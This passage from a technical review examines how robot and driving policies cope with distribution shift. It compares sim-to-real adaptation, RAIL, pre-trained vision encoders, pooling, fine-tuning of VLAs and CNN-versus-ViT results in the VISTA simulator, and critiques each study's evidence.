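Real demonstrations made the largest difference in pick and place. A policy trained in simulation without them almost always failed on the real robot. This is the clearest evidence that adaptation itself helped, because the real demonstrations tied the policy to the target domain.

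Greater visual variety brought no gain. Training only in simulation, with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds, gave just 10.9% success, but that policy had no real demonstrations, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The visually altered copies also weren't tested on unseen objects, where variety might have helped more.

The drawer task gives the best evidence for practice. Supervised training on about 160,000 steps of simulated data, generated by a policy trained with reinforcement learning, raised success only from 10% to 20%. Letting π0.5 practise, with a similar total amount of simulated data, raised it to 65%. This agrees with the theory behind DAgger. In pick and place the difference was only 6 percentage points, and the supervised version was evaluated in a single session.

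Practice also depended on a competent starting policy. When reinforcement learning began directly from the pre-trained VLA, without initial supervised training on the task, the policy never succeeded on the real robot. On the drawer task, the full method with 20 real demonstrations beat training on 200 real demonstrations alone. This saving in human work required about a day to build the simulator, which served all four tasks, and roughly 11 hours of computation.

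### Adapting after detecting a shift

An engineer can't always collect target data before deployment. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, propose RAIL, a method that starts to adapt when a robot spends too long in unfamiliar states. Before deployment, it fits one statistical model to the states in expert demonstrations and another to those in a larger collection of mixed quality. During use it averages the two models' likelihoods:

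$$\kappa(s)=\frac{p_E(s)+p_S(s)}{2}$$

Here p_E comes from the expert data and p_S from the mixed collection. In the tests, RAIL began an update if κ stayed below 0.4 for more than 20 time steps. The update works as follows:

1. Collect the states the robot reached during the shift and the actions its policy chose there.
2. Update a discriminator, a network that distinguishes stored expert examples from these new ones. States with a lower κ have less influence.
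3. Retrain the policy on its own actions, giving more weight to those that resemble expert behaviour.

If the discriminator assigns an action probability d of coming from the expert, the action's weight is d/(1 − d). An action with d = 0.8 therefore counts 16 times as much as one with d = 0.2. At deployment, the robot needs the stored expert data, the two state models, the discriminator and enough computing power to retrain, but no reward or new expert labels.

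Yoon and Seo tested RAIL on four simulated walking and running robots by adding random noise to their state readings. All the online methods started from the same policy, and RAIL improved it more than GAIL did. Ordinary behaviour cloning on the robot's own actions made the policy worse because it copied mistakes along with good actions. Updating only after a detected shift gave better results than updating continuously and cut training time by about 54%.

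RAIL had much of its robustness before it adapted online. Under the strongest noise, its initial policy scored 48.6 on the two-legged Walker2d robot, compared with 1.3 for ordinary behaviour cloning. That advantage came from the additional demonstrations and the way RAIL weighted them.

Sensor noise is a favourable test for this method, because the expert's action for the robot's true state remains correct. If the floor became slippery, the stored demonstrations could lead the robot to take actions that no longer work. The detector also checks only whether states are familiar, so it could miss a hidden change like the one in ContactBench's doors.

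## Transfer learning: fifteen pre-trained vision models under changed scenes

Unlike domain adaptation, transfer learning may work without data from the target setting, provided the pre-trained vision network's features stay nearly the same when the lighting or the tabletop changes. Burns, Witzel and colleagues tested this idea on robot manipulation with 15 pre-trained networks in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023).

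### How the comparison worked

Each network served as a frozen encoder. The researchers used behaviour cloning on ten demonstrations per task to train a two-layer policy that mapped the encoder's features and the robot's joint readings to an action.

Five of the ten tasks came from FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen where a robot arm opens a microwave or turns a knob. The other five came from Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as hammering a nail. Two camera angles and three random seeds per task gave 60 policies per encoder. The researchers tested every policy in its training scene and under ten changes of lighting, texture or distractor objects, none of which altered the task itself. This gave 9,000 evaluations under changed conditions.

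Five encoders were ResNets, a widely used family of CNNs, and ten were ViTs. They also differed in their pre-training data and in how strongly the pre-training altered its images:

| Pre-training | Encoders | Image alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, or restyled copies | 1 ResNet, 2 ViTs | crops, flips |
| DINO and MoCo v3, on ImageNet without labels | 2 ResNets, 3 ViTs | crops or resizing, colour changes, blur |
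| Masked autoencoding, on ImageNet without labels | 1 ViT | crops, resizing |
| R3M and VIP, on first-person video | 2 ResNets | crops |
| MVP (two versions), mainly on video of hands and objects | 2 ViTs | none |
| CLIP, on 400 million image–text pairs | 1 ViT | crops |
| DINOv2, on 142 million images | 1 ViT | crops, colour changes, blur |

DINO and MoCo v3 train a network to produce similar features for differently altered copies of the same picture. Masked autoencoding, which MVP also uses, hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.

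### Robot-specific pre-training did not help under shift

R3M, VIP and the two MVP models were designed for manipulation or control. In the training scene, R3M and VIP comfortably beat the standard image networks. That advantage disappeared under changed conditions, where the best of the four ranked seventh out of 15. The ViT trained with DINO beat R3M, VIP and the larger MVP under every kind of shift except distractors in Meta-World. The smaller MVP had the most striking drop, from 39.86% success in the training scene to 6.63% under shift.

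The amount of pre-training data did not explain the ranking. R3M was pre-trained on first-person videos with over three times as many frames as ImageNet, and DINOv2 did worse than the original DINO both in the training scene and under shift, despite its far larger data set. Burns and colleagues conclude that the choice of image alterations in pre-training matters more than whether the images have labels. The ViT trained on restyled photographs supports this. Its pre-training used only crops and flips, but the restyling had already scrambled the textures, and the model did well under shift.

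The same pattern leaves the case against robot data incomplete. All four manipulation encoders had trained with crops alone or with no augmentation, and the study did not retrain any of them with DINO's stronger augmentations. It therefore can't separate the effect of the videos from the effect of the mild augmentation.

Later results suggest that the ranking also depends on the test. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) compared encoders in four domains and found no single best one. R3M did well in a simulator that imitates real indoor scenes. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) used reinforcement learning rather than imitation. Frozen DINOv2 features gave 72% success at the first of its three levels of visual change. Frozen features from masked autoencoding gave at most 35%, less than the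 52% that the same learning algorithm reached without a frozen encoder.

### ResNet against ViT

Six of the seven encoders that did best under shift were ViTs. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ten of the 15 encoders were ViTs and a random ordering would put nearly five of them in the top seven. The better evidence comes from three pairs in which a ResNet and a ViT had the same pre-training data and image alterations:

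| Pre-training | Result under changed conditions |
|---|---|
| DINO | ViT much stronger |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | ViT much stronger |
| MoCo v3 | about equal |

The MoCo result suggests that the ViT's advantage depends on how the network learned, because architecture alone should have produced a similar advantage in all three pairs. Of the two pairs that favour the ViT, the DINO pair is the better controlled comparison, with 22 million weights in the ViT and 23 million in the ResNet. In the classification pair, the ViT had also learned from the outputs of a larger network, which may have contributed to its lead.

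*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar interaction in the training conditions. They trained a small policy on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated manipulation tasks, and changed only the image encoder. In this experiment, they continued to train the encoder along with the policy.

| Encoder | Random starting weights | Pre-trained weights |
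|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 74.5% |
| ViT-S/14 | 78.1% | 97.0% |

The ResNet did slightly better than the ViT without pre-training, but the pre-trained ViT led the pre-trained ResNet by 22.5 points. The pre-trained ViT came from DINOv2 and the pre-trained ResNet from ImageNet classification, so the models in the right-hand column differ in both architecture and pre-training. The researchers acknowledge that they lack a ViT pre-trained on classification, which would help separate the two effects. They also used one training seed and did not test unfamiliar conditions.

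By contrast, *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap* (Yardi, Biruduganti and Ankile, 2025) compared 23 encoders and reports that features from CNNs changed less than those from ViTs when irrelevant parts of the environment changed. The study scored the features offline, both for this stability and for how much information they held about the correct action, because an encoder that returned the same numbers for every image would be perfectly stable but useless for control. The best encoders did well on both measures.

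### Attention that outlines objects

Burns and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which encoders stay reliable. For ViTs, the best predictor was how closely the network's attention follows the outlines of objects, even though nobody had trained it to draw outlines. They call this emergent segmentation and measure it on PASCAL VOC, a collection of ordinary photographs in which people have marked the objects:

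1. Pass a photograph through the ViT. Besides its patches, the network has a summary token, an extra element that gathers information from the whole image.
2. In the last attention layer, read off how much weight the summary token gives each patch. The layer computes several such maps in parallel, so average them.
3. Enlarge the averaged map to the size of the photograph and convert it into a mask of pixels that count as the object.
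4. Compare this mask A with the human outline B using the Jaccard index, and average over the photographs:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If the mask covers 500 pixels, the object covers 400 and they share 300, together they cover 600 and the index is 300/600, or 0.5. Perfect overlap gives 1. The calculation requires no robot data or further training.

Across the ten ViTs, a higher index correlated with higher success under shift, probably because a summary drawn mostly from objects changes little when the table gets a new texture. Distractors are objects too, so attention that follows objects might follow the wrong one. The researchers tested this with one, three and nine distractors, and the ViTs with the highest index still had the highest success. In the example Burns and colleagues give, distractors lowered accuracy by 37% for features with this property and by 85% for features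 without it.

Two measures from image classification were less predictive for ViTs. The first is ImageNet accuracy, which measures how often a simple classifier can name the object from the frozen features. These features can support accurate classification while containing little information about the object's position, which a robot needs to grasp it.

Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat covered in elephant skin. It correlated with robustness among the ResNets but not among the ViTs. With DINO training, the ViT had almost no shape bias but was far more robust than the ResNet, which had a strong one. Burns and colleagues suggest that shape bias matters less for a ViT because a ViT keeps the same spatial resolution in every layer, while a ResNet's resolution shrinks.

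The predictors were not all tested on the same models. ImageNet accuracy and shape bias require a classifier, which was available for only seven ViTs and three ResNets. The three missing ViTs were both versions of MVP, one of which fell to 6.63%, and the ViT trained by masked autoencoding on ImageNet. The Jaccard index was tested on all ten ViTs, and including extreme cases like these can strengthen a correlation. The shape-bias trend among ResNets is based on only three networks.

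### The check on a real robot

The researchers then compared two ViT encoders of the same size on ALOHA, a two-armed robot, using 50 demonstrations of picking up a screwdriver. One encoder came from MoCo v3, which has a high Jaccard index, and the other from MVP. For the test, they moved the screwdriver and changed the direction of the light. The MoCo v3 policy succeeded in four of ten trials and the MVP policy in none. The MVP policy failed to locate the screwdriver, while the MoCo v3 policy found it reliably but often gripped it at the wrong point.

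The result agrees with the simulations but is weak additional evidence. If the two encoders were equally good, four successes would split this unevenly by chance about 9% of the time. The study doesn't report success rates for the original position and lighting, so MVP's failure may not have come from the shift. Unlike the simulated changes, moving the screwdriver required a different motion. The training method also updated the pre-trained encoder, so the experiment didn't test frozen features.

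### Pooling: how the policy reads the features

An encoder produces features for many parts of the image, and most policies reduce them to a single vector before choosing an action. For a ViT this is usually the summary token, and for a ResNet the average over the image. The table's texture can then affect the vector even when it has nothing to do with the task. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, changed only this step, known as pooling. They kept the encoder frozen and added a small attention layer with a learned query q:

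$$\mathrm{AFA}(q,F)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,(FW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)FW_V$$

For a ViT, each row of F holds the features of one patch. The matrix W_K turns these features into vectors that can be scored against the query, and W_V turns them into the content to pass on. Dividing by the square root of d_k, the dimension of the query, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to one. Imitation training adjusts q and both matrices, so patches that help predict the expert's action come to receive more weight.

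Suppose ten of 196 patches show the gripper and the object. In a plain average, they contribute 5% of the result. If each scores 4 points higher than every other patch, it gets about 55 times the weight of any of the others, and the ten together contribute about 75%. A new tablecloth then changes much less of what the policy receives, as long as the patches showing it still score low.

Tsagkas and colleagues tested the layer with seven ResNets and seven ViTs on ten Meta-World tasks, training each policy on 25 demonstrations. In the training scene, the layer raised average success only from 63.1% to 66.4%. Under new lighting and tabletop textures, it gave the best results for 11 of the 14 encoders and tripled success for some. The exceptions were CLIP, R3M and a ViT trained on classification.

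Extra trainable weights alone can't explain the gain, because TokenLearner, another pooling method with learned attention, did poorly both in the training scene and under shift. The researchers suggest that TokenLearner's attention weights depend entirely on the current image and become unreliable when the scene changes, while a fixed query keeps selecting the same kind of content. Spatial softmax, which outputs the image position where each feature is strongest, helped slightly in the training scene, but under shift it usually did worse than using no special pooling.

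Encoders trained by masking gained most from the new layer, so some of MVP's weakness in the 15-model ranking may have come from how the policy used its features. The information needed for the task may have been present in the patches but poorly represented in the summary.

Tsagkas and colleagues also measured attention on the robot's own demonstrations instead of ordinary photographs. The share of attention on the robot and the task objects correlated with success under shift at 0.81. The entropy of attention, which is higher when attention is spread more widely, correlated with success at −0.87. They conclude that the choice between a CNN and a ViT plays a small role, but their encoders also differed in pre-training, and the ViTs were much larger than the ResNets.

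When a real robot had to put a small box into a tin in the original scene, the policy scored 87.5% without the new layer and 85% with it. With up to seven distractors on the table, it scored 17.5% without the layer and 75% with it, from 20 trials per condition. In a smaller test of pushing an object across a surface, the success rate under changed conditions was 0% without the layer and 100% with it, from 16 trials in total.

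Other researchers group the patches into "slots", each meant to represent one object. *STORM* (2026) adds a slot layer to a frozen vision model and reports better robustness to distractors than with the model's ordinary patch features. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) cites an earlier large comparison in which slots also helped under new lighting, textures and clutter.

Like TransMASK, learned pooling selects inputs by imitation error, so it could also favour a false cue such as a brake light.

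### Freezing or fine-tuning the encoder

Freezing a pre-trained encoder preserves whatever robustness it has, but also keeps features that may not suit the task. In the LIBERO experiment by Chen and colleagues, freezing the pre-trained ViT lowered success from 97.0% to 77.2%, about the same as a ViT trained on the task from scratch. Fine-tuning also outperformed freezing in robots that use images from touch sensors. *Evaluating Tactile Foundation Models for End-to-End Imitation Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports average success on four real tasks of 38.8% without pre-training, 65.3% with a frozen pre-trained encoder and 81.7% with fine-tuning.

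Fine-tuning can also help in unfamiliar scenes if the frozen features are a poor match for the task. *X-IL* (2025) tested policies on RoboCasa, a benchmark that requires generalisation to new scenes and objects. Frozen CLIP features did poorly on most tasks, while fine-tuned ResNets did well. The encoders also differed in architecture and pre-training, so fine-tuning alone may not explain the gap.

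The risk comes from narrow demonstrations. If they all show one wooden table, the imitation error doesn't penalise features for depending on the wood grain. Fine-tuning can then remove the model's useful insensitivity to texture without causing any visible problem in the training scene. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes this trade-off in models that match images with text, where ordinary fine-tuning improves results on familiar data but makes them considerably worse on unfamiliar data. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on robot actions degrades a VLA's visual features, and that keeping them aligned during training improves performance under unfamiliar conditions.

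*VLA-Retain* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers took five VLAs already fine-tuned on LIBERO and trained only the visual module further, on images from new camera positions. They then compared each model before and after this training on the same 10,030 simulated episodes, which covered seven kinds of shift. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Success with new cameras, before → after | Average change on the other six shifts | Worst change on another shift |
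|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.2% → 94.5% | +1.4 | −2.8 |
| π0.5 | 70.7% → 92.7% | −0.3 | −3.9 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 80.8% → 83.4% | −5.2 | −12.4 |
| NORA-1.5 | 6.0% → 34.7% | −10.1 | −17.8 |
| X-VLA | 19.6% → 89.0% | −4.6 | −10.7 |

In a second set of runs, training on sensor noise caused smaller average losses of 1.0 to 2.5 points for four models and a gain of 0.3 points for OpenVLA-OFT. Across both sets, success with reworded instructions fell in nine of ten cases. The language part of the model had not changed, but it now received different visual features from those it had been trained on. General forgetting explains only part of the damage, because success on the original tasks fell by at most 3.8 points, except for a 13.4-point drop in NORA-1.5 after camera training.

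The benchmark measures how further tuning affects models that had already been fine-tuned once, so it doesn't show how much of the pre-trained robustness the first round removed. In its results, a large gain on the intended shift didn't guarantee a gain on the others. All five models did better overall when trained on a broader mixture of shifts than on one, but each still got worse on at least one kind of shift.

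Smaller updates are one way to limit the damage. *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) found that small changes to the image encoder improved success on tasks that need precise alignment, while larger ones reduced it. Xu and colleagues tried a related approach that needs no further training and averages the visual weights from before and after tuning:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

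With α = 0.75, X-VLA lost about 10 of the 69 points it had gained on new cameras, but its average loss on the other shifts disappeared. OpenVLA-OFT lost 2.4 points on new cameras and gained slightly on the other shifts. Penalising changes to the features themselves was less reliable. X-VLA went from an average loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 1.2, but OpenVLA-OFT went from a gain of 1.4 to a loss of 23.1.

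## Two comparisons of vision architectures in the same driving simulator

Among the 15 encoders that Burns and colleagues tested, only three pairs matched a ResNet with a ViT. Two driving studies focused on architecture, each training different networks on the same recorded drives, but their results disagree. *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) found that CNNs and networks that divide the image into patches crashed about equally often after a change of season or time of day. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) found that a ViT did much better than a CNN. Both studies tested their policies in closed loop in the same simulator, VISTA, so the disagreement must come from other differences in their designs.

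### How VISTA turns a recording into a test

A recorded drive shows only the views from the driver's own path. VISTA lets a policy leave that path. Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *VISTA 2.0*, describe the steps that the simulator repeats as the car moves:

1. Calculate the car's new position from its speed and the policy's steering.
2. Find the recorded frame taken closest to that position.
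3. Project the frame's pixels into three dimensions to reconstruct the scene.
4. Render the scene from the car's new viewpoint.

The images look realistic because they come from a real camera. But these steps change only the viewpoint, so testing a policy in snow requires a drive recorded in snow. That drive may also differ from the training drives in roads and lighting.

VISTA can also produce recovery examples. It places the car off-centre or at an angle, and a controller that knows the car's exact position calculates the steering needed to bring it back. This steering becomes the label for the rendered image, as with Pomerleau's shifted road images. The VISTA researchers call the method guided policy learning.

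In tests by Amini and colleagues on simulated city roads, a small CNN that had learned only from human driving crashed in 14.6% of runs, compared with 0.4% for the same CNN trained with recovery examples. They also started a real car 2 metres from the lane centre and pointed 30 degrees off the lane direction. It recovered in 27% of trials without recovery examples in training and in 90% with them. In open-loop tests on daytime recordings, however, the policy trained with recovery examples had nearly five times the squared steering error of the other. A comparison of architectures can therefore depend heavily on whether the training data include recoveries.

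### Twenty-one networks with the same training recipe

Lechner and colleagues used about five hours of recorded driving. They trained every network on summer and winter drives and kept the autumn, spring and night drives for testing. Each policy received a 160-by-48-pixel image and controlled only the steering, while the speed stayed constant. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road before covering a set distance.

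Nine of the 21 networks were CNNs, ranging from a plain seven-layer network to recent designs such as ConvNeXt. The other twelve cut the image into patches but combined the patches in different ways. ViT and Swin use attention, which Swin restricts to small windows. MLP-Mixer and gMLP use fully connected layers, FNet uses a fixed mathematical transform, and ConvMixer uses convolutions. This selection helps separate the effect of patches from that of attention.

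The researchers tuned each network separately. They tried four learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the weights, and kept the best. They then tried four strengths of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They compared the settings by their prediction error on held-out driving data. Every network trained for 600,000 steps on data that included VISTA's recovery examples and random changes to brightness and colour.

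None of the networks crashed in 8,400 runs under summer and winter conditions. These test drives came from the same seasons as the training data but did not overlap with it. Under the other conditions, every network crashed in at least some runs. The table gives average crash rates calculated from the published counts, with 200 runs per network and condition.

| Condition | Nine CNNs | Twelve patch networks | Lowest and highest of all 21 |
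|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 15% | 10% | 0% and 32% |
| Spring | 22% | 30% | 12% and 36% |
| Night | 49% | 45% | 16% and 67% |
| All three | 29% | 28% | 15% and 40% |

The overall averages support the paper's conclusion that neither family is more robust, but they combine differences that partly cancel out. In spring, eight of the nine CNNs crashed in fewer than 50 runs, while only two of the twelve patch networks did. In autumn, the patch networks do better on average, but only because of two ResNets. The other seven CNNs also average 10%.

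Individual networks differed far more than the two families did. The larger gMLP crashed in 88 of 600 runs (15%) and ResNet-18 in 239 (40%). The paper's overall crash rates, 9% and 24%, make this difference look smaller because they include another 400 summer and winter runs in which nothing crashed.

Some of the differences between networks could be due to chance. A crash rate of 30% in 200 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 24% and 37%, and that range doesn't include variation between training runs. Lechner and colleagues report training networks more than once for their arcade-game tests, but not for their driving tests. In Codevilla and colleagues' NoCrash tests, changing only the random seed used in training greatly affected a driving policy's success.

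### Does scale explain the differences?

The researchers first concluded that data diversity probably mattered more than architecture. Their experiment could not test this because all 21 networks learned from the same drives. It showed only that changing the architecture did not solve the problem.

The conclusion changed when the work appeared at a robotics conference under a new title. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels*, name scale as the strongest factor in closed-loop performance under shift, regardless of architecture. The 2022 crash counts allow a check of this claim, because eight of the designs came in a smaller and a larger version:

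| Design | Crashes in 600 runs, smaller → larger | Crashes in the 200 night runs, smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 207 → 131 | 118 → 70 |
| Swin | 187 → 133 | 99 → 65 |
| MLP-Mixer | 174 → 130 | 110 → 48 |
| gMLP | 180 → 88 | 123 → 31 |
| FNet | 225 → 173 | 133 → 54 |
| ConvMixer | 198 → 199 | 110 → 111 |
| ResNet (18 and 34 layers) | 239 → 220 | 118 → 115 |
| RegNet | 142 → 156 | 80 → 96 |

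Increasing network size helped five of the six patch designs, and almost all of the benefit came at night. At night, the six smaller patch networks crashed 693 times and the six larger ones 379 times. In autumn and spring combined, they crashed 478 and 475 times, respectively.

The two CNN designs show no clear benefit from size. The plain seven-layer CNN, with roughly 5 million weights, crashed in 145 of 600 runs, while ResNet-34, with about four times as many weights, crashed in 220. These counts therefore support a narrower claim than the revised paper makes, which is that larger patch networks coped better with darkness but larger networks were not generally more robust.

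### Arcade games with corrupted images

To check whether their conclusions held beyond driving, Lechner and colleagues trained the same 21 networks to imitate a game-playing program in 13 Atari games. Each network learned from 2 million examples per game. During recording, the researchers replaced 10% of the program's actions with random ones but kept the program's choice as the label, so the data also included examples of how to continue after a mistake. The networks received the last four frames in greyscale, and the researchers reused the settings they had tuned for driving.

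With normal images, no network was best across all the games, and most did about as well as the program they had copied. CNNs were among the best slightly more often than the other networks. The most surprising failure was in Pong, one of the simplest games. Both versions of gMLP, the design with the fewest driving crashes, scored −21, the lowest possible result, while every other network scored between 10 and 13.

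The researchers then corrupted the images in four games, using two strengths of each corruption:

- blur over areas of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels
- a blank square of 6 by 6 or 12 by 12 pixels in the middle of the 84-by-84-pixel screen
- brightness raised by 16 or 32, on a scale from 0 to 255
- brightness lowered by 16 or 32
- random noise of up to 16 or 32 in either direction

They report one score per game, averaged over all ten corruptions. The family averages below come from those scores.

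| Game | CNNs, normal → corrupted | Patch networks, normal → corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,460 → 942 | 1,486 → 1,117 |
| Beamrider | 6,497 → 5,067 | 6,388 → 5,051 |
| Qbert | 12,778 → 6,923 | 12,695 → 7,203 |
| Seaquest | 4,308 → 3,086 | 4,217 → 2,846 |

All four games became much harder for both families. The researchers saw a minor trend in favour of patch networks under corruption, but the averages support it only weakly. Patch networks did clearly better in Alien, slightly better in Qbert, about the same in Beamrider and worse in Seaquest.

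The results also show no general advantage for attention. The two ViTs averaged lower scores than the CNNs under corruption in every game except Alien. The best score in Qbert, 9,180, came from FNet, which doesn't use attention. Because each score combines all ten corruptions, the results can't show whether one family handles blur better and another handles noise better.

### A ViT well ahead of a CNN

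Mallak and Maalouf trained their main policies only on rural roads on dry summer days with other cars present. They describe each test by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They count how many of these factors differ from training. Snow on a winter road counts as two changes, in season and weather.

The policies controlled both steering and throttle. A run succeeded if the car drove for 200 simulator steps, or 6.7 seconds, without a collision or other failure ending the run. Averaged over 15 changed environments, the success rate was 36.9% for a fully connected network, 40.4% for a CNN and 57.2% for a ViT. With 100 runs in each environment, the gap of almost 17 points between the CNN and the ViT is too large to be chance variation between test runs.

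A ViT given frozen features from a pre-trained network did much better still. Its success was 84.0% with DINO features, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2, a model trained to connect images with text. The table shows how success changed with the number of altered factors.

| Policy | No change | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Average with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 100% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 40.4% |
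| ViT | 100% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 57.2% |
| ViT on BLIP-2 features | 100% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| ViT with 16 frames | 61.0% | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% | 49.2% |
| Recurrent CNN with 16 frames | 59.0% | 54.0% | 45.3% | 39.4% | 47.0% |

The gain from pre-trained features, about 27 to 31 points, was larger than the gap between the CNN and the ViT. This gain doesn't strengthen the case for ViTs, because the study did not test features from a pre-trained CNN or a CNN policy that used the same features. In Burns and colleagues' matched pairs, the ViT's advantage depended on the pre-training method.

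The strongest policy, the version with BLIP-2 features, was also by far the slowest. It needed about 2.4 seconds per decision, during which a car at 30 kilometres per hour travels about 20 metres. The plain ViT needed 17 milliseconds. DINO features took about 40 milliseconds, which is close to practical for a camera that records 30 frames a second.

### Where pre-trained features help

*See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for separate environments. It predates the factor study, has the same first and last authors, and uses the same training condition. The score is the average share of a roughly 20-second run that the car completed before its first failure. Each policy in the table encountered types of cars that were absent from training.

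| Environment | CNN without pre-training | ViT pre-trained on images | BLIP-2, all patches | BLIP-2, random half of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, spring, day | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Rural, autumn, day | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Rural, winter, snow, day | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Rural, summer, night | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Urban, summer, day | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
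| Urban, summer, rain | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Urban, summer, night | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The CNN needed little help from pre-training in spring and autumn daylight. Pre-training made the largest difference in snow and darkness, for which the summer drives had provided almost no relevant training data. An average over all environments therefore depends strongly on how many of them contain snow or darkness.

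The last column shows the method Mallak and colleagues propose, which removes a random half of the patches in every frame and keeps the rest in their original positions. They do this because attention in a pre-trained ViT has already mixed information from the whole image into every patch, so a policy that receives all the patches can rely on accidental combinations of them. Removing the patches raised the average score under changed conditions from 0.84 to 0.90 and made each decision 2.4 times as fast. Eight of the nine versions they tried beat the policy that received all patches.

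Whether pre-trained features help can depend on how the policy receives them. One of the paper's baselines uses a separate segmentation network to divide the image into objects and gives every pixel of an object the same features. It averaged 0.47 under shift, compared with 0.55 for the CNN without pre-training. Its score was also low in the training condition (0.72, while the others completed every run), probably because the segmentation missed parts of the scene.

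### Which changes did most damage

Mallak and Maalouf also calculated the average loss of success for each change, relative to the condition in which a policy had trained:

| Change | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Rural to urban and day to night | 29% |
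| Autumn to summer and day to night | 69% |
| Spring to summer and day to night | 81% |
| Spring to summer, day to night and cars to animals | 83% |

This order partly matches the 21-network comparison, where night caused the most crashes and spring caused more than autumn. The two studies may not be fully independent on this point, since both use VISTA recordings from a small group of collaborating researchers.

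The low figure for rain is less reliable. Every listed rain test of the summer-trained policies is also urban, so none isolates the effect of rain. Rain is the single change only for a BLIP-2 policy that had also trained on dry city roads. That policy succeeded in 93.1% of runs in urban rain, about 6 points below its success on dry rural roads. The average drop of 31 points at night includes weaker policies. Night lowered the success of the BLIP-2 policy trained only on summer days by about 8 points. The averages therefore don't show that night is four times as harmful as rain for a given policy.

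The combinations are also hard to interpret. Urban roads and darkness each removed 31% of successes. If their effects were independent, together they would remove about 52%, but the measured drop was 29%, less than for either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting at night makes the edges of the scene visible again.

The BLIP-2 policy succeeded in 60.6% of runs on dry urban roads in summer daylight, 84.8% on urban roads at night, and 80.7% in urban rain. Street lighting can't explain the higher success rate in rain. VISTA doesn't generate weather or darkness, so these tests use different recordings, and the dry daytime ones probably show more difficult streets. The CNN in the earlier paper also did better in urban rain than on dry urban roads.

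The difficulty of dry urban daylight also explains why the BLIP-2 policy's average success fell slightly from one change to two, then rose to 89.8% with three. The three averages cover five, seven and three different environments, and dry urban daylight appears only in the first two groups. Without those tests, success falls from 96.1% with one change to 91.6% with two and 89.8% with three.

The results for the severe combinations of season and night have a different weakness. Testing a change from spring to summer requires a policy trained in spring, and the only one described is a plain ViT trained on five recorded drives. The only policy described as trained in autumn learned from a single drive, and its results include an 85% drop when the season changed to spring. The researchers compare these results with single-factor averages that include stronger policies. To show that two changes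 do more harm together than separately, they would need the same policy's drops for each change alone and for both together.

### More drives or different drives

Mallak and Maalouf report that more training data raised average success under shift by 11.8 points. That figure compares a ViT trained on five spring drives (45.4%) with one trained on 14 summer drives (57.2%), so both the season and the amount of data changed. A ViT trained on five summer drives reached 52.4%, so going from five drives to 14 within the same season added only 4.8 points.

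The choice of drives mattered at least as much as their number. One autumn drive gave 51.5%, more than five spring drives and almost as much as five summer drives. Five winter drives gave 50.9%. The researchers also recommend winter training for deployments where only one factor is likely to change, because the winter-trained policy succeeded in 98.0% of such tests. But only one test in their list of environments differs from winter training by a single factor, and that test replaces cars with animals, so the result doesn't show how well winter training prepares a policy for a change in only light, season or road.

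Training on several environments gave more useful evidence. The researchers trained a ViT on BLIP-2 features from one, two or three environments:

| Test environment | Rural summer day | Plus rural summer night | Plus urban summer day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural summer day | 100% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Rural winter day with snow | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| Urban summer rain, cars | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
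| Urban summer rain, animals | 84.8% | 81.0% | 94.1% |

Adding night drives did not improve success in urban rain. Adding dry urban drives raised success in urban rain by 13 to 14 points. Success on snowy rural roads fell by about 5 points. More variety helped when it introduced the kind of road used in the test, which gives some support to Lechner and colleagues' initial emphasis on data diversity. But this experiment used only one architecture, so it can't show whether a CNN would have gained as much.

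### Sixteen frames instead of one

Mallak and Maalouf also trained a ViT and a recurrent CNN on 16-frame sequences covering about one second each. Under changed conditions, the 16-frame ViT succeeded in 49.2% of runs, compared with 57.2% for the single-frame ViT. The recurrent CNN succeeded in 47.0%, compared with 40.4% for the single-frame CNN.

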